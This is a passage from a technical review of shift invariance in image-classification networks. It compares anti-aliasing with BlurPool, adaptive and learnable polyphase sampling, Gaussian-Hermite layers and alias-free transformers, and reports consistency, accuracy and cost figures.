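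The measures also differ. A classifier on an early layer can give the same answer after a one-pixel shift even though the feature map has moved, so the layer can count as stable by that measure but would score low on a cosine test over long distances. In the final layers, Azulay and Weiss's test counts a change whenever two nearly equal category scores swap order, while the cosine barely changes.

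Subsampling cannot explain the drop in similarity from fc7 to fc8, and fc8's shorter vector should instead raise similarity. The drop may reflect a different baseline similarity between objects. Another possible cause is that the weights of fc8 have to separate 1,000 categories, many of them closely related, which could amplify small differences that remain in fc7.

AlexNet's later layers shrink the part of the feature vector that changes with position, but they keep most of the left-right information, since the left-right classifiers of Lee and colleagues worked almost as well on fc8 as on fc6. Computing the invariance metric at every layer of one pre-trained network, for shifts of 1, 32 and 100 pixels, would show where the position-dependent part shrinks and where strides make it larger.

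## Whether anti-aliasing can deliver global invariance

If strides cause the grid pattern, blurring each feature map before a stride discards part of it should reduce the pattern. Zhang added this blurring to standard networks, and Lee and colleagues repeated their cosine test on the modified networks. The grid pattern faded, but most of the drift across the frame remained. Later methods make a network exactly invariant, provided that whatever a shift moves off one side of the image comes back on the other.

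### BlurPool

Max pooling with a stride of two takes a dense maximum and then discards every second value. Zhang keeps both operations and puts a blur between them:

1. Take the maximum at every position.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.
3. Keep every second value.

Zhang's BlurPool layer blurs a feature map and then subsamples it. A strided convolution becomes a convolution with stride 1, followed by rectification and BlurPool. Average pooling is already a weak blur followed by subsampling, so BlurPool replaces it directly. Zhang's main filters have weights [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] or [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], divided by their sum.

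The table shows the effect of the blur, with weights 1, 2, 1, on 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, the signal used earlier to show how max pooling fails. The signal is treated as circular.

| Step | Original signal | Signal moved one place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 |
| Every second value kept | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

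Without the blur, the two outputs were 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The blur raises the similarity to 0.95 and changes the averages from 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 for both. The averages would match for any circular signal, because the weights 1, 2, 1 spread half of each value over the even positions and half over the odd ones. The narrower and wider filters do the same. A network that averaged over all positions directly after BlurPool would therefore be exactly invariant, but real networks have more layers in between.

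On ImageNet, the three filters raised ResNet-50's consistency under random shifts by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points, with the widest filter gaining most. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because a blur removes information. Doubling the number of layers to ResNet-101 raised consistency by only 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. The blur also made labels more stable under changes other than shifts. In short clips that add slight noise, blur or rotation to a photograph, the widest filter reduced how often ResNet-50's label changed between frames from 7.9% to 6.9%.

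The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 when the training pictures had no shifts. A VGG network's consistency rose from 88.1% to 96.3% with the filter five values wide. With shifted training pictures, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.4%, while accuracy on shifted test pictures fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

Zhang left some strides without blur. In ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2, the first strided convolution runs on the full-size image, and evaluating it at every pixel would take a lot of computation, so he added no blur there. AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4. He ran it with a stride of 2 and no blur, then blurred before downsampling by the remaining factor of 2. Three quarters of all shifts already break invariance at the first stride, so some of the anti-aliased ResNet-50's sensitivity to shifts may come from its one untreated strided layer.

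### Similarity after anti-aliasing

Lee and colleagues tested the versions whose filter is five values wide. The table gives the average cosine similarities, with the change from the untreated network in brackets.

| Network and layer | Large patch, centre | Large patch, top left | Small patch, centre | Small patch, top left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.936 (+0.008) | 0.826 (−0.004) | 0.882 (+0.008) | 0.740 (−0.014) |
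| AlexNet fc7 | 0.981 (+0.004) | 0.947 (−0.002) | 0.971 (+0.004) | 0.927 (−0.004) |
| AlexNet fc8 | 0.970 (+0.015) | 0.930 (+0.012) | 0.956 (+0.019) | 0.898 (+0.009) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.975 (+0.014) | 0.948 (+0.003) | 0.962 (+0.013) | 0.909 (−0.012) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.970 (+0.016) | 0.943 (+0.012) | 0.956 (+0.021) | 0.908 (+0.011) |

Anti-aliasing raises similarity at the centre anchor in every row. For ResNet-50 with the large patch, similarity rises from 0.961 to 0.975 at the centre but only from 0.945 to 0.948 at the top left. For the same network with the small patch, top-left similarity falls from 0.921 to 0.909. Across the four corners, five layers and two patch sizes, similarity falls in 19 of 40 comparisons.

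A rough calculation shows why the centre gains more than the corners. It assumes that the shortfall from 1 has a fixed part, caused by the ripple at almost every position, and a part caused by drift, which grows in proportion to distance. The average distance from a corner is twice the average distance from the centre. For the untreated ResNet-50 and the large patch, the shortfall is 0.039 from the centre and 0.055 from the top left. The difference of 0.016 is therefore the drift over the average distance from the centre, which leaves 0.039 − 0.016 = 0.023 for the ripple. The same calculation for the small patch also gives 0.023.

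With anti-aliasing, the two shortfalls for the large patch are 0.025 and 0.052, which gives a drift of 0.027 and a ripple of about zero. The blur has removed the ripple, but the drift has grown and cancels most of the gain at the corners. In MobileNetV2 the ripple falls from 0.023 to 0.003 and the drift rises only from 0.023 to 0.027, so its corners improve too. The model is crude, since it gives a negative ripple of −0.015 for the anti-aliased ResNet-50 with the small patch. Each anti-aliased network was also trained separately, so the blur itself may not have caused the larger drift.

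Lee and colleagues conclude that anti-aliasing does not significantly improve global invariance. This holds for ResNet-50, fc6 and fc7, but it is too strong for MobileNetV2, whose similarity rises at every corner, by up to 0.030 with the small patch. But without a baseline for different objects, it is unclear whether the blur made MobileNetV2 less sensitive to position or made all its feature vectors more alike.

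The blur reduces the effect of an object's alignment with the sampling grid, but it does not remove the drift. The drift likely comes from the image border and, in AlexNet, the position-specific weights of fc6, which the blur does not change.

Conversely, global average pooling in the VGG networks of Alabau-Bosque and colleagues greatly reduced the sensitivity to shifts but left the ripple from pooling, particularly at higher input resolutions. The ripple is easy to overlook because, for the Multi version, it is visible only in the plot without normalisation.

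### How the next nonlinearity undoes the blur

Anti-aliasing does not fully remove the local fluctuations either. Azulay and Weiss ran their one-pixel tests on anti-aliased versions of three modern networks. When they placed a small photograph on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predicted category still changed in about 15% of cases, compared with 18% to 20% for the untreated PyTorch networks in their main test. The anti-aliased networks were stable for photographs that resembled the training set, but for the least typical ones a one-pixel shift changed up to 20% of predictions.

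Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining loss of invariance to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. In their example, subsampling a blurred spike with a stride of two keeps either the values 4 and 4 or the values 1, 6 and 1, depending on the spike's position. Both sets add up to 8, but a rectifying unit with a threshold of 5 outputs zero for the first set and responds to the 6 in the second. Azulay and Weiss print an output of 6, which is right for a unit that passes any value above 5 unchanged. Ordinary rectification after subtracting 5 would give 6 − 5 = 1. Their conclusion holds in both cases because the output still depends on the spike's position.

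The same thing happens to the two outputs in Zhang's example. A unit that subtracts 0.8 and rectifies turns [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] into [0, 0.2, 0, 0.2] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75] into [0, 0, 0, 0].

More blurring does not guarantee global invariance. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) shows that even after an ideal filter removes every frequency too high for the stride, the signals sampled from an image and its shifted copy differ slightly, and rectification then clips them differently. Squaring would avoid this problem, because after an ideal blur the squares of the sampled values have the same sum for both signals, but standard networks do not use squaring as their nonlinearity.

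### Choosing the sampling grid from the signal

Removing all strides avoids the problem but takes too much computation for large images. Chaman and Dokmanić keep the strides and change which values each layer keeps. A layer with a stride of two can start at an even or an odd position in each direction, which gives four possible sampling grids. When the image moves by one pixel, the four sets of values stay the same, but each set lies on a different grid. An ordinary layer always uses the same grid, so it keeps a different set after the move.

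Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, calculates the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of each set over all channels and keeps the set with the largest norm. In the example, the dense maximum 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 splits into 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, and the layer keeps the second set because its norm is larger. After the shift, the dense maximum 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 splits into 1 1 1 1 and 1 0 1 0, and the layer again keeps 1 1 1 1. The later layers receive the same values in both cases, possibly shifted by one position, so rectification cannot make the values differ. Global average pooling at the end removes any remaining shift.

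The method has no trainable weights and works before any training. With circular shifts of up to 32 pixels and circular padding, it raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 80.39% to 100%, and accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. The best of three blurs reached 87.88% consistency. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined the method with the two wider blurs, 2 of the 50,000 test images produced sets of equal length with one blur and 10 did with the other, which kept consistency just below 100%.

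Exact invariance also holds on unfamiliar pictures, unlike learned invariance. When CIFAR-10 pictures were turned upside down, consistency fell from 97.84% to 84.94% for a ResNet-18 trained on shifted pictures and from 98.19% to 89.21% for one with the widest blur, but stayed at 100% for one with adaptive sampling. All three classified fewer than half of the upside-down pictures correctly, so the network with adaptive sampling often gave the same wrong label at every shift.

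The longest set is not necessarily the most useful, so *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) uses a small network to score the four sets and keeps the one with the highest score. The network applies the same weights to each set and averages over positions, so a shift reorders the scores without changing their values. On ImageNet with circular shifts, a ResNet-18 with this rule was 100% consistent and slightly more accurate than with the fixed rule (67.39% against 67.05%). In a ResNet-101, the learned rule chose the longest set only 20.57% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random choice.

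### Exact and nearly exact methods from 2025 and 2026

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, choose an origin instead of choosing among grids. Their layer finds the largest value in a feature map and describes the map relative to that point as a sum of smooth waves that fade with distance. It then rebuilds a smaller map from this description. A circular shift moves the largest value and everything around it together, so the smaller map is identical, not just shifted, and the layer does not need global pooling to remove movement. This description also blurs the map, because it leaves out the finest detail.

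On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with these layers was 100% consistent and 95.54% accurate, compared with 94.48% accuracy for adaptive polyphase sampling with a blur, 94.28% for the blur alone and 91.96% for the untreated network. The advantage was smaller in ResNet-50 (94.40% against 94.07% for polyphase sampling) and absent in ResNet-20 (91.72% against 91.75%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.92% against 77.12%. Singh and colleagues tested only images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so they do not show how the method performs on ImageNet.

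Gabot and colleagues extended the learned choice of grid to radar images, whose pixels are complex numbers. All their networks with polyphase sampling were 100% consistent under circular shifts of one to nine pixels, while blurred networks were 93.5% consistent when they used complex numbers and 95.4% when they used real numbers. The polyphase networks' accuracy ranged from 76.38% to 84.97%, depending mainly on how the sampling layer turned complex scores into real ones. The blurred complex network reached 81.56%, so exact invariance did not guarantee better classification.

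Polyphase sampling guarantees invariance only for shifts by whole pixels, but camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and Soudry therefore designed a transformer that is also stable under fractional shifts. It enlarges each feature map before a nonlinearity, then filters out the fine detail that the nonlinearity adds and shrinks the map again. Its attention step computes weights from sums over all positions, which do not change under a shift, and the network receives no information about where its tiles are. The table gives results, in percent, for three versions of XCiT-Small, the larger of the two sizes they tested, on ImageNet with circular shifts.

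| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The alias-free transformer is not perfectly consistent because it keeps the usual nonlinearity. A polynomial nonlinearity would make it perfectly consistent, as in Michaeli's earlier work on alias-free convolutional networks, but using one substantially reduced the transformer's accuracy.

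### Objects that move inside a fixed frame

The proofs for polyphase sampling and for the Gaussian-Hermite layers assume circular shifts and circular padding. The cosine test satisfies the assumption about shifts, even though it moves an object inside a fixed frame, because the background is plain white. A circular shift moves the patch and wraps only white pixels around the edges, so the 10,000 images of one large patch are exact circular shifts of one another.

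A ResNet with adaptive polyphase sampling at every stride, circular padding and global average pooling would therefore produce the same feature vector at all 10,000 positions, unless two sampling grids tied for selection. Its heatmap would be 1 everywhere. This result requires both adaptive sampling and circular padding. With circular padding alone, ResNet-50 would produce identical vectors whenever the object moved by a multiple of 32 pixels, so the drift from tile to tile would disappear but the ripple within each tile would stay. With adaptive sampling and the usual zero padding, an object near the edge would still affect the features differently from one in the middle.

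Real photographs don't meet the condition. When a bird flies past a row of trees, only the bird moves, so the new picture is not a shift of the old one and no theorem applies. When the camera moves, some scenery leaves the frame on one side and different scenery enters on the other.

Chaman and Dokmanić measured how much of the advantage remains in a more realistic test. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with zero padding, added a three-pixel black border to each test image and then cropped the image at random positions. The table shows the consistency, in percent, of these networks and of networks with circular padding tested under circular shifts.

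| Network and test | Untreated | Widest blur | Adaptive sampling | Adaptive sampling and widest blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, circular | 90.88 | 98.19 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, zeros and crops | 90.81 | 95.13 | 95.12 | 96.25 |
| ResNet-50, circular | 88.96 | 97.38 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, zeros and crops | 90.42 | 94.70 | 95.21 | 96.01 |

With zero padding and shifts made by cropping, adaptive sampling is no better than the blur in ResNet-18 and only half a point better in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18 it removes about half of the label changes, and the rest presumably come from the border. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that small differences at the edge grow from layer to layer and spread over the whole map, which destroys invariance even without strides. A changed edge could also make adaptive sampling pick a different grid when two grids have nearly equal norms, which can't happen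 when a blur is used with a fixed grid.

On ImageNet, the gap between theory and practice is wider. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the standard way, with zero padding and random crops, and tested it on crops shifted by up to 32 pixels. Consistency was 89.2% for the unmodified network, 90.91% with a blur, and 91.43% with a blur and learned polyphase sampling. Changing the strides therefore prevented only about a fifth of the label changes. Some of the remaining changes may be reasonable, because a 32-pixel shift replaces a seventh of a 224-pixel image and can cut off part of the object.

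The alias-free transformer's guarantee also covers only circular shifts. Michaeli and Soudry tested it on crops moved by up to six pixels, scoring each picture on its worst shift, and it did better than the untreated and polyphase versions and three other transformers. They did not test shifts across the frame. None of these studies of exact methods repeats the cosine test with an object at every position, so the prediction of a completely flat heatmap is still unconfirmed.

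### Cost in computation and accuracy

Singh and colleagues timed single layers on small inputs. BlurPool took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary max pooling, adaptive polyphase sampling 9.5 times and the Gaussian-Hermite layer 10 times. Pooling layers account for only a small part of a network's running time, so the whole network slows down much less. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues timed a ResNet-101 on batches of 32 images. Each batch took 68.7 milliseconds with a blur alone, 77.7 with a blur and adaptive sampling (13% longer), and 83.6 with a blur and the learned rule (22% longer). The learned rule added about 1% to the number of weights.

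Alias-free networks take much longer to train. On eight graphics processors, the small transformer took 69 hours without changes, 98 with polyphase sampling and 487 with the alias-free design. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the difference mainly to the Fourier transforms that enlarge and shrink the maps, which current graphics processors run inefficiently. For the radar images, an epoch took about 33 minutes with one version of the learned polyphase rule and complex numbers, 22 with a blur and complex numbers, and 6 with a blur and real numbers.

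The effect on accuracy is mixed. Azulay and Weiss warned that a network forced to treat all positions alike could do worse on photographs, because photographers place their subjects predictably, which makes position a useful clue. In convolutional networks, however, the exact methods mostly raised accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.16% to 77.14% with a blur and the learned rule. In the transformers, polyphase sampling lowered accuracy by 2 points in the smallest version and by 0.7 points in the larger one. Circular padding, which puts opposite edges of a photograph side by side, could also lower accuracy, but in the smallest transformer it left accuracy unchanged at 70.4%.

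These results come from networks trained with the new layers in place, so people who want pre-trained features have fewer options. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues switched a trained ResNet-101 from the learned sampling rule to the fixed one, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 0.1%, although both rules guarantee the same invariance. Anti-aliased features are easier to obtain because Zhang has published trained anti-aliased versions of the common networks.
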